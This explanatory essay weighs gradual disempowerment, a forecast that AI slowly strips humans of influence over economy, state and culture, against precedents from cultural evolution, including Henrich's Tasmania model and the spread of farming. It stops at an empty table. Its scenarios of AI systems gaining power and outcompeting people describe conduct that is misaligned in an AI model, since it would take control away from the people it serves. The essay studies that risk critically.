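# Agriculture and cultural evolution as precedents for gradual disempowerment

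## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with deliberate misuse, such as new bioweapons, or with AI systems that abruptly turn on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could slowly lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes without anyone plotting it, because each replacement of a person by a machine makes sense at the time.

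One reason to take this forecast seriously is that something like it may have happened before. Over many thousands of years, human societies gained knowledge, while each person came to hold a smaller share of it. Some societies also replaced others or their ways of life. The usual example is farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, separately in several regions. It spread largely by replacing foragers (people who live by hunting and gathering) or their way of life. The theory of cultural evolution connects these events.

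Cultural evolution is change in what people know, believe and do, as people copy some learned variants more than others. Muthukrishna (2024), in *A Theory of Everyone*, a public lecture in Sydney, named variation, transmission and selection as the three ingredients of any evolutionary system. For example, families in a village might store their grain in different ways (variation). Neighbours notice whose grain stays dry and copy that family (selection), and children learn the method from their parents (transmission). After some generations the whole village stores grain well, though perhaps nobody can explain why the method works.

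Cumulative culture is learned knowledge that builds up over generations until no one could invent it alone in a lifetime. *Eureka!*, a paper on how innovation develops, describes the process as a ratchet, in which people adopt a practice, make it a little more complex or efficient, and pass on the improved version. A good blacksmith may see how to improve a plough but, starting from nothing, would not even work out how to make iron.

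### Why replacing people might cost them their influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers normally use for whether an AI system does what people want, and they trace it to two causes. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot stray too far from human needs without breaking down. The authors think this dependence on people may well matter more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

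The economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. People can buy things mainly because they are paid to work. If AI does the work instead, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and their tastes have less and less influence on what firms make.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the authors argue that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. They also point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because it compares states that differ in how much they need their citizens, though oil states are unusual in other ways too. David Duvenaud, one of the authors,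 goes further in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He says liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

"Gradual Disempowerment" applies evolutionary theory directly to culture. Ideas and practices have always needed human hosts. A practice that badly harmed its hosts tended to disappear when their community lost out to others, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. Once AI systems can create, select and pass on cultural material, an idea can spread without benefiting its human hosts, or without having any.

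According to the paper, competition keeps people from simply stopping. A firm that keeps close human oversight of every decision loses business to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) restates the idea as a build-up of many local, often rational delegations at every level of society.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still support themselves, but the government no longer relies on their taxes and now has power over them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might then feel forced into full-time activism, since the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. It also isn't enough for each AI system to do what its user asks, because the drift comes from the incentives of society as a whole.

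The authors distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off, and may grow richer, but have less and less control. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and ties between tribes are in some ways livelier than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The authors think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

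Kulveit and colleagues extrapolate very little from the past. They stress that AI breaks with history, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people indispensable, and even the worst regimes relied on human labour and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. They use oil states and Indigenous cultures to illustrate particular mechanisms. The claim that human history as a whole has been heading towards disempowerment comes from other sources, chiefly research on cultural evolution.

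### Muthukrishna and the Post-AGI workshops

Michael Muthukrishna is the researcher most often named in this connection. He is Professor of Economic Psychology at the London School of Economics and New York University, according to his LSE staff profile, *Dr Michael Muthukrishna*. He trained as an engineer and studies how culture turns individual minds into collective intelligence. He also has a stake in AI, as chief science adviser to the start-up Electric Twin and founder of the London School of Artificial Intelligence. In *Cultural Evolution and Human Cooperation*, an invited talk to a workshop on cooperative AI at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he discussed how strangers came to live and work together peacefully.

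He is connected to gradual disempowerment through a series of workshops whose organisers include Duvenaud and Kulveit. The workshops are about what society might look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. At the first, in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes spoke on how technology had eroded welfare in the past, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud put the usefulness of historical parallels first among the day's themes. The second workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025.

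*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* listed Muthukrishna as a speaker on "Cultural Evolution and Alignment" at the third workshop, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. The announcement gives the talk's title but doesn't describe its content. The talk may have addressed one of the workshop's themes, what happens when humans are no longer the only source of ideas, but this is a guess. At least one talk from the San Diego meeting is available in full, as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), but no recording, transcript or summary of Muthukrishna's talk appears to be public, so it cannot support any claim about Muthukrishna's views.

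In his mostly hopeful 2024 lecture, he called himself "pretty bullish on AI" and described it as a fourth line of information, after genes, culture and a lifetime's experience, that lets people search and recombine what humanity has learned. But he expected something like serfdom if a few people own AI, it drives other businesses out, and everyone else comes to rely on it completely. Most people would then lose influence to other people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this danger but are more concerned with power that passes to AI systems themselves.

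### The argument from precedent in five steps

The argument is a composite. Muthukrishna, his frequent co-author Joseph Henrich of Harvard, and several writers on AI have each supplied parts of it.

1. Shared knowledge outgrew individuals. This is Muthukrishna's own claim. In the lecture he said that not even the smartest people could recreate the world they live in, and he described a society as a "collective brain", a population of connected people who store and produce knowledge together. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* adds that people have at best a partial grasp of how most things around them work, and do not notice.

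2. Individuals specialised and became dependent on one another. This is his claim too. Each person solves a small part of a problem and everyone benefits, but today nobody could survive without the technology that results. His favourite evidence is much older than any profession. Human jaws are too weak and human guts too short for a diet of raw food alone, yet people have no genes for cooking or for making fire, so their bodies rely on something they must learn from others.

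3. People's unaided competence shrank, and perhaps their brains did too. The part about brains comes from Henrich. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, that human brains have been getting smaller for 10,000 years, possibly because specialists who share the mental work need less brain each. *Shrunken Social Brains?* also reports a reduction after farming began. Muthukrishna's published theory addresses the opposite change: Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, with Henrich among them, modelled why brains *grew*. In the lecture he spoke of people getting smarter, and did not mention shrinking brains.

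4. More capable societies displaced less capable ones. Both men say this. Muthukrishna said that farming made people shorter but let their populations grow and out-compete the hunter-gatherers around them. He reasons about the present in the same way: a country that chose on its own to slow its growth would lose out to those that kept growing. Henrich's examples include the spread of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa, of farmers into Europe and of the Inuit across the Arctic. He also warned Patel against reading history as one long march to victory, since groups sometimes copied their neighbours instead of fighting them, and many expansions ended in collapse.

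5. AI may do the same to humanity. Here the writers on AI take over. Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs able to pool everything they know would see humans much as larger societies saw the isolated people of Tasmania. Henrich found the potential interesting but said he had no strong opinions, and he still thought of AI as a tool, because it is humans who have things they care about. Kulveit and colleagues arrive at a similar forecast through their argument about who needs whom. The author of *The Shrinking Brain*, a blog essay, at first expected AI to shrink human brains as farming supposedly had, and then gave the idea up. Critics have objections to the wider forecast as well: *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for one, points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

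### Competence, dependence and influence

Between the second step and the last, the subject changes twice. Specialisation concerns *dependence*, or needing other people's knowledge or work to live as one does. Shrinking abilities, or brains, concern *competence*, or what a person can do unaided. The forecast about AI concerns *influence*, or how far people's wishes affect what their economy, state and culture do. People often use evidence that one of these has risen or fallen as evidence about the others.

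People can become less self-sufficient without losing influence. A surgeon in a modern city could not feed herself for a month without shops. She is far worse at getting food than a forager, and she depends almost totally on farmers, drivers and power station workers. But she may have a good deal of influence, partly because those same people depend on her. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people's influence comes largely from being needed by others. A long history of growing *mutual* dependence is therefore no evidence that people have lost influence, and may be the reason they have as much as they do. The danger begins when dependence becomes one-sided, so that people need AI systems but the systems, or their owners, no longer need people.

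Recent work on AI makes similar distinctions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence, and it denies that dependence must lead to this outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which considers individual users and chatbots, treats deferring to a model as harmless unless it leaves the user with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own.

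The distinction also exposes a gap in the historical argument. If the five steps are right, farmers gave up some competence and came to depend on one another, yet they displaced foragers who had kept their competence. Henrich makes a similar point about the Neanderthals, who had larger brains than the people who replaced them but lived in smaller groups. So the loss of ability and the loss of territory happened to different people. The forecast about AI requires both to happen to the same people, because humans would come to rely on AI much as farmers relied on each other, and then lose ground to it as foragers lost ground to farmers.

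Henrich's closest example of this double loss is the Dorset, a people the Inuit displaced in the Arctic. The Dorset had probably lost some of their technology before the Inuit came. But Henrich thinks they lost it because their communities had spread out and lost touch with each other, which is nearly the opposite of relying too much on a capable partner.

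## How can a population know more than any of its members?

Henrich's explanation of the Dorset's losses relies on a general claim that how much a society knows depends on how many people in it learn from one another. If he is right, a group can lose skills that all its members want to keep and can also build up skills that none of them could have invented.

People cut off from such a group can do surprisingly little. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes 27 American frontiersmen who set out in 1854 to cross the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke, they could not catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. They signaled to one another with gunshots, but nobody heard them because high-pitched sounds carry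 badly through forest (the Cuna used drums). Six men died before a British survey team, with Cuna canoes and guides, rescued the rest.

These men had large brains, a common language, ample supplies at the start and every reason to cooperate. They lacked the knowledge that the Cuna had built up over centuries or longer. The story is good evidence that people need such knowledge, but it doesn't explain where the knowledge comes from.

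### Where new ideas come from

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, trace new ideas to luck, the recombination of existing ideas and small improvements. In their view, a society's inventions don't depend on a particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. They reject the usual answer that a few brilliant people invent things and everyone else copies them.

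Luck includes copying mistakes as well as workshop accidents. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, but he recognised what he had found only because he had already learned about rubber's defects from a company that made it. His invention depended on other people's knowledge as well as on the accident.

Recombination happens when previously separate ideas come together in one person's mind. This would explain why several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelling widely among islands. The incandescent light bulb is an example of progress through small improvements. At least 22 people had made one before Edison and Swan, who get the credit, made theirs a commercial success.

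Muthukrishna and Henrich chose these examples themselves, and they admit that nobody had systematically compared the three sources. The simultaneous discoveries are probably the strongest evidence, since they are hard to explain if everything depends on rare individual brilliance. Still, only two people out of millions discovered natural selection, so individual differences must matter to some extent. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept this, but they think those differences come largely from what each person has had the chance to learn.

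How fast a society innovates depends, on their account, on three things:

- *Sociality* is the number of people and how much contact they have. More people have more accidents, and more contact lets more ideas meet.
- *Transmission fidelity* is how accurately people copy one another. Teaching, writing and a long childhood all improve it.
- *Transmission variance* is how much people differ in what they make of the same lesson. Most departures from the standard method are failures, but if learners can tell who does best, they will copy the rare success and ignore the rest.

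The three can work against each other. If everyone is in touch with everyone else, they may all copy the same few people, and the variety disappears. The best level of contact should therefore be short of the maximum. Muthukrishna and Henrich believe that real societies are still well below that level, mainly because real social networks are much sparser than those in laboratory studies.

They also argue that a large collective brain makes its members individually cleverer, at least by the standards of IQ tests. They conclude that these tests largely measure how much of a society's stock of mental tools a person has picked up. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, each additional year seems to have added 3.7 IQ points. Among the Tsimane, who forage and garden in Bolivia, age explained about half of the variation in young people's scores in villages with schools,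 but less than 1% in villages without them. So the growth of shared knowledge need not make individuals less competent, and it has probably made them more competent at the tasks that schools prepare people for. A Tsimane teenager who has never seen a test may still be far better at finding food.

### Henrich's model of skill and population size

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a short mathematical model that is the standard explanation for why the number of people should affect how well they do something, and not only how many things they think of.

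Suppose N people are learning a craft, such as making arrows. Each has a skill level, z, which could be how straight their arrow shafts are. Every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best arrow maker. Most fall short, because arrow making is hard to learn by watching. A few do better than the person they copied, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

Henrich describes the results of copying with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The curve peaks at a distance α below the skill of the person copied, so α is the typical copying loss. It is larger for crafts that are harder to copy. A second number, β, sets the width of the curve and is larger for crafts in which learners' results vary more.

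The change in average skill from one generation to the next then follows in three steps.

1. Call the best person's skill h. The peak of the learners' curve is at h − α. The average of a Gumbel distribution is always 0.577β above its peak (0.577 is a mathematical constant, named after Euler). The learners' average skill is therefore h − α + 0.577β.

2. The best person's own generation also had skills spread along a Gumbel curve. The best of N draws from such a curve is, on average, β ln N above the average draw, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the old average was h − β ln N.

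3. Subtract the old average from the new one, and h cancels out:

   Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here Δz̄ is the change in average skill per generation. Loss from copying lowers it, and the chance to copy an exceptional person raises it. A larger group is likely to contain a more exceptional person.

Skill holds steady when the two forces cancel. Setting Δz̄ to zero gives ln N = α/β − 0.577, so the critical number of learners is

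N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β for a craft, N* is e^6.423, or about 616 people. In a group that size, the best arrow maker is 6.42β better than average, and the average learner ends up 6.42β worse than the best, so average skill stays the same. It falls by about 1.1β each generation with 200 learners and rises by about 1.2β with 2,000.

Small changes in how hard a craft is to copy greatly change how many people are needed to sustain it. A group needs 227 people if α/β is 6 and 1,674 if it is 8, and each extra unit multiplies the requirement by about 2.7. Better teaching can therefore have the same effect as a much larger population. Doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the change in average skill per generation.

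The model also implies that one group can improve at easy crafts while getting worse at hard ones. With 800 learners, a craft with a ratio of 6 improves and a craft with a ratio of 8 decays. Eventually people give up the hard craft or settle for a simpler version they can maintain. This can happen without anyone becoming less intelligent or deciding that the old craft isn't worth the trouble.

The model's main weakness is that α and β are unknown for real crafts. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate them. Without such estimates, the figure of 616 can only illustrate how the model works and can't be used to predict anything about an actual group. Even a fairly good estimate would leave a wide range for the critical number, because it depends so steeply on α/β.

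### Experiments, islands and languages

Psychologists can test the mechanism in experiments where each "generation" of participants learns a task from the one before. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three independent sets of these experiments, including work by Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues and by Derex and colleagues. When the task was complex enough, skill built up over the generations if learners could see several people's work. Participants mostly copied the most successful person, but they also borrowed from the runners-up when they could.

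Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues also tested how skill is lost, by starting with a generation of experts. Skill fell faster, and settled at a lower level, when each learner had fewer people to copy. This is close to a direct test of Henrich's argument about loss. Derex and colleagues varied group size and likewise found that cultural complexity depended on it. Group size makes little difference to tasks so simple that almost everyone copies them correctly, as the model would predict. These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism can work, but they can't show that it was strong enough to matter in prehistory, when people had years to practise and other reasons to keep or drop a tool.

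Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Kline and Boyd compared 10 groups of fishers and farmers in Oceania and found that islands with more people or more contact with other islands had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Islands suit this question because the sea limits who can learn from whom, but ten is a small sample. Cities show a similar pattern, with more inventors and new patents per person as they grow, though this may be partly because they attract people who were already inventive.

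Muthukrishna and Henrich added their own test, using 11 European languages. A language is more efficient if its predictable words are short and its longer words carry more information. Languages with more speakers were more efficient in this sense, with a correlation of 0.83, or 0.77 after adjusting for how the languages are related (0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). They call the result preliminary, and could not rule out that widely spoken languages differ because so many adults learn them as a second language.

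### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain the case of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when land joined the two. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left a strait 200 km wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people on record, with about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

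Tasmanians appear to have lost some technologies they once had. Bone tools appear in Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had vanished. The islanders may have used some of them to sew warm clothing, which they lacked when Europeans met them. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, although at least one archaeologist suspects that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals rather than from fishing. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that easy skills can improve while hard ones decay.

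Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 800 learners for any one skill. By his formula, 800 learners can sustain crafts with a ratio of α to β up to roughly 7.3, compared with about 8.9 for 4,000 learners. He argues that because of the flood, the pool of learners was no longer large enough to sustain the hardest crafts.

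The Tasmanians probably didn't lack these tools just because their climate made them unnecessary. Henrich compares them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who also lived on a cold coast and hunted seals and birds, but had bows, harpoons, nets and sewn clothes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger peoples to the north. Still, a single comparison can't rule out the effects of all the other differences between the two places.

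Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the Tasmanian case and the model. They note that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that the other missing items may never have existed on the island. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre, and learned a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. If a small population loses its hardest skills first, bone points should have been among the last things the Tasmanians stopped making.

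This objection seems serious to me because it challenges the one prediction that separates Henrich's theory from a general story of decline.

This objection does less damage to Henrich's claim that the Tasmanians ended up with few tools, since a small group would also be slow to invent new ones. The two sides also disagree about the surviving crafts. Henrich describes Tasmanian boats as crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled along, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy.

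The critics dispute the model's assumption about whom people copy. They argue that in most small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and that there is hardly any evidence of a society in which everyone seeks out the single best practitioner. In simulations where learners copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, population size had no effect on skill. The critics also doubt that people drop a craft when their skill slips. A village that used to net 100 fish a day and now nets 90 might practise more, trade more or put up with the smaller catch.

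Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people first learn from their parents, then update what they know if they meet someone clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa mostly name a parent when asked who taught them. Yet young Aka men learn elephant hunting from great hunters, and the Aka recently took up the crossbow, which their parents could not have taught them. The reply also lists many later models, built on different assumptions, in which larger or better-connected populations still accumulate more culture under at least some conditions.

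Henrich had in fact allowed for parents in 2004. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation becomes

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the critical population size stays the same. However, the equation gives no change when p is zero, so it assumes that children on average match their parents with no loss. If copying a parent is as error-prone as copying an expert, the group needs more people than the original formula implies. The reply is right that a little expert-copying is enough to make population size matter, but the threshold is less certain than it appears because it depends on that assumption about parents.

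The evidence from field studies is also disputed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and another of 45 food-producing groups supported the theory. The other six did not, and four of those found that only the riskiness of the environment mattered. Henrich and colleagues reply that the relevant number is how many people share information, and that a census of one group is a poor measure of this when its members are constantly in touch with their neighbours. This defence is reasonable and follows from the original model, but it makes the theory harder to test because researchers must measure contact as well as population size. Even the two favourable studies left out specialisation, which might make a society's tools more complex by giving each craftsman more practice.

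In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper because it would require a detailed review of the evidence, and added that little in the theory depends on this one example. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) answered in the same issue of the journal with *Reply to Henrich et al*, whose subtitle counts the Tasmanian effect among "red herrings". Experiments and a range of models support the theory even without Tasmania. But Tasmania is the best-known example of a people losing skills through isolation, and it is too uncertain to rely on heavily in a larger argument about history.

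### How culture could have made brains grow

So far in this section, brains have stayed the same. But if survival depends on learning from others, natural selection should favour brains that are good at it. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, brains grew because larger ones could store and manage more learned knowledge, whether animals acquired it alone or copied it from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues used a computer simulation of evolution to test whether the hypothesis is internally consistent.

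Their simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or five or six million years at human rates. For simplicity, there is only one sex. Apart from occasional mutations, each individual inherits four traits from its parent: its brain size, its tendency to learn from others instead of alone, its tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and its ability to tell which adults know most.

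A newborn starts with no knowledge and has two chances to learn. In the first, it either copies its parent or works things out alone. How much it learns by copying depends on what the parent knows and how accurate copying is, while how much it learns alone depends on the size of its own brain. In the second, which represents a longer childhood, it may work things out alone, copy a knowledgeable adult from its parent's generation, or learn nothing more. Its brain size limits the total knowledge it can hold.

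Some individuals then move to another group, and each individual either survives to reproduce or dies. Larger brains raise the risk of death. An individual with no knowledge has a 1% risk of dying before it can reproduce if its brain is size 10, 25% at size 50, and 100% at size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk by an amount that depends on how well the environment rewards knowledge. Survivors who know more tend to have more offspring, and groups that know more can support more members.

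Suppose that a mutation gives someone a slightly larger brain. If there is nothing to put in it, the extra capacity is only a burden. This is especially likely for an individual that copies its parent, because the parent's smaller brain can't hold enough to fill the child's. But if the adults in the group have plenty of knowledge spread among them, the benefit of a larger brain outweighs the burden. Its owner survives and adds to what others can copy. The group grows, and because more people means more to learn, it becomes worth spending longer learning. That favours still larger brains.

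Under most conditions this loop never got going. The authors counted a simulated species as having cumulative culture only if an average member had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone. To get there, a species needed all of the following:

- Copying had to be very accurate. When everyone began by learning alone, cumulative culture required almost perfect copying. When everyone began as a copier, an accuracy of about 85% was enough.
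- Its ancestors had to be good at learning alone, or there would have been nothing worth copying. They could not be too good at it, though, or copying would never have caught on.
- The environment had to reward knowledge well enough to pay for large brains.
- Reproduction had to be fairly evenly shared. When a few knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, brains grew quickly at first, but the groups lost their variety and often died out.

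These narrow conditions would explain why many animals learn from each other but only humans have built up so much knowledge. The need for near-perfect copying is partly an artefact of the model, which was deliberately made hard for social learners by having some of them miss the second round of learning altogether. The theory also predicts that the loop can run backwards, producing smaller brains if copying became less accurate or knowledge harder to reach. This is relevant to the claim that human brains have recently shrunk.

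### How well the predictions fit

The authors treated the outcome of each run as an imaginary species and compared these species with real primates. The figures are correlations.

| Relationship | Simulated species that mainly copy | Simulated species that mainly learn alone | Real primates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 (0.36 allowing for shared ancestry) |
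| Brain size and length of juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

The simulation's most impressive result is that brain size and group size become linked, even though nothing in it links them directly. The link is stronger among species that copy. This might explain why biologists find the link in primates but not in hoofed animals or carnivores, which learn less from each other.

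The match for social learning is less informative than it seems. Each species' figure is its tendency to copy multiplied by the size of its groups, which makes it comparable with field observations. Among the copying species, this figure is almost the same as group size (the correlation is 0.98), so the second row of the table largely repeats the first.

The simulation does poorly on the juvenile period. Real primates with larger brains have distinctly longer childhoods, but in the simulation the relationship is weak, and it appears only if the analysis includes species that, like humans, rely on copying almost entirely. Among species that copy a moderate amount, which stand in for capuchins and chimpanzees, it is about zero. The comparison is imperfect because the simulation's measure is closer to adolescence than to the whole of childhood, but this is still one of the patterns the theory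 was supposed to explain.

Biologists had published all of these primate correlations before the simulation existed. The simulation was not tuned to match them, but reproducing known patterns is still easier than predicting unknown ones. Later reviews report broader support. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes an analysis of 184 primate species that accounted for shared ancestry, and *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* cites similar associations in whales and dolphins.

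The best-known rival is the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that brains grew in an arms race of deceit and manipulation within groups. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* explains that this could also produce runaway growth, so the speed of human brain growth can't show which explanation is right. Henrich's 2023 article relies on experiments with children. When children could use their understanding of other minds either to learn from a partner or to manipulate one, they used it to learn, even when that left them somewhat worse off. This is suggestive, but children's behavior today is indirect evidence of what drove evolution two million years ago. Both explanations may also be right. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution* treats social scheming as one of many learned skills that could have driven the process, which makes the cultural theory more plausible but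 also harder to disprove.

### What limits the size of a brain

Human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years and are now about 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's. They could not keep growing forever, no matter how useful it was to know more.

Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy. An animal can support more of it by using less energy in other tissues, changing how it reproduces or eating better. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that our ancestors relied heavily on eating better, through hunting tools, knowledge of where to find roots and honey, and above all cooking. On this view, culture helped supply the energy for the brains it required. But in the simulation the burden of a brain rises with the square of its size, so each further increase takes more knowledge to offset than the one before.

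Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Women's pelvises changed to allow larger heads, which requires some extra energy, and human babies are born earlier in their development than other primates, with much of their growth still to come. Even so, large heads still make birth difficult.

Muthukrishna and colleagues expect knowledge to keep growing after brains reach these limits, as people divide it among themselves, copy it more accurately through formal schooling, and delay having children to spend longer learning.

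## What did farming change about what each person knew and needed?

According to *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023), human brains stopped getting larger roughly 200,000 years ago or earlier, long before farming began about 12,000 years ago. If people began to divide up knowledge because it no longer fitted into one head, they had plenty of time to do so as foragers. In Muthukrishna's account, farming fed many more people, who could then divide knowledge much more finely.

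In *A Blueprint for a Better Future Based on Cultural Evolution*, a summary of his book *A Theory of Everyone* (2023), Muthukrishna explains the change in terms of energy. Hunter-gatherers, he writes, got a one-to-one return on their time, since how much they ate depended on how long they spent finding food. When game was large and easy to find, their numbers grew until food was scarce again. Farmers stayed put and used crops to turn sunlight into a reliable supply of food, which made farming a "solar technology", as Muthukrishna told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone*. Farmers multiplied and pushed foragers onto land unsuited to crops. The farmers' larger groups came up with more new ideas and laid the foundations for cities, where many people could share ideas.

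The abundance didn't last, because the population grew to match the new food supply and the amount of food per person fell again. Muthukrishna sees this cycle of abundance and scarcity throughout the history of life. So even in his account, farming made societies larger but didn't make most farmers richer for long.

Muthukrishna argues that because no one can learn everything, people came to copy much of what they did without understanding it. He illustrates this with an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, who showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box by poking a stick first into the top and then into the side. When a transparent box made it clear that the first poke did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped that step, but the children still copied both.

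People who copy like this can live among specialists. A farmer can use an iron plough without knowing how to smelt iron, as long as somebody else does. But this makes people dependent on specialists, as Muthukrishna also describes in the book. He writes that globalisation increased efficiency through specialisation but also concentrated production. Taiwan alone makes nine out of ten of the chips in the world's phones, laptops and web servers.

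### How a person's share of knowledge shrinks

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how each person's share of knowledge can fall without anyone learning less.

Suppose that each of N people knows C things. Everyone has a fraction s of this knowledge in common, and nobody else knows the rest of what a given person knows. The common part counts once towards the society's total, and each person's private part counts separately. The society therefore knows

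Cs + NC(1 − s) = C(s + N(1 − s))

things altogether. Dividing C by this total gives one person's share, which is 1/(s + N(1 − s)).

Suppose each person knows 1,000 things (C = 1,000), and whatever they don't share with the whole group is known only to them. If 100 foragers in a band share 90% of their knowledge, the band knows 900 + 100 × 100, or 10,900 things in total, and each forager knows about 9% of them. If 10,000 farmers in a district share only half of their knowledge, the total is 500 + 10,000 × 500, or just over five million things, and each farmer knows about 0.02% of them.

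A farmer in this example knows the same number of things as a forager. The share of the total that each person knows falls mostly because there are more people. If the 10,000 farmers had as much knowledge in common as the foragers do, each would still know only 0.1% of the total. The first of the five steps in the argument from precedent, that shared knowledge outgrew individuals, would therefore be true of almost any society that grew, whether or not its members became less able.

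The formula also exaggerates, because it assumes that no two people have the same speciality, when in fact potters know much the same things as other potters. If the 10,000 farmers belong to 100 trades with 100 members each, and the members of a trade all know the same things, the total drops to 50,500 and each person's share rises to about 2%. The share of the total that each person knows also doesn't show how much people depend on one another. A farmer doesn't need most of those five million things, and might live well by relying on a smith, a potter, a healer and a few others.

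### What a society gains and risks by dividing its knowledge

A craft is easier to lose if only a few people know it. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, used a computer model to compare this risk with the gains from specialization. They divided simulated populations into "guilds" that shared no knowledge, and counted how many "tools" (items of knowledge) each population could keep.

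In the model, people invent tools at a constant rate per person, and on average one invention in ten catches on. A tool that has caught on can still disappear by chance. This is less likely in a big guild, where more people can remember the tool. It is more likely if the guild already has many other tools to remember. The number of tools stops growing when gains and losses balance. With the authors' standard settings, a guild of n people gains 0.0001n tools per time step and loses t × (0.002/n) × 1.001^t, where t is the number of tools it has. Setting these equal gives

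t × 1.001^t = 0.05n²

When t is small, 1.001^t is close to 1, so doubling the guild roughly quadruples its tools. A guild of 10 keeps about 5 tools and a guild of 20 about 20. When t is in the thousands, limited memory slows this growth, and doubling the group from 10,000 people to 20,000 raises the number of tools only from 6,630 to 7,850. Dividing into guilds therefore gives a large population more tools and a small one fewer.

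| Simulated population | Tools if undivided | Tools if divided into ten guilds |
| --- | --- | --- |
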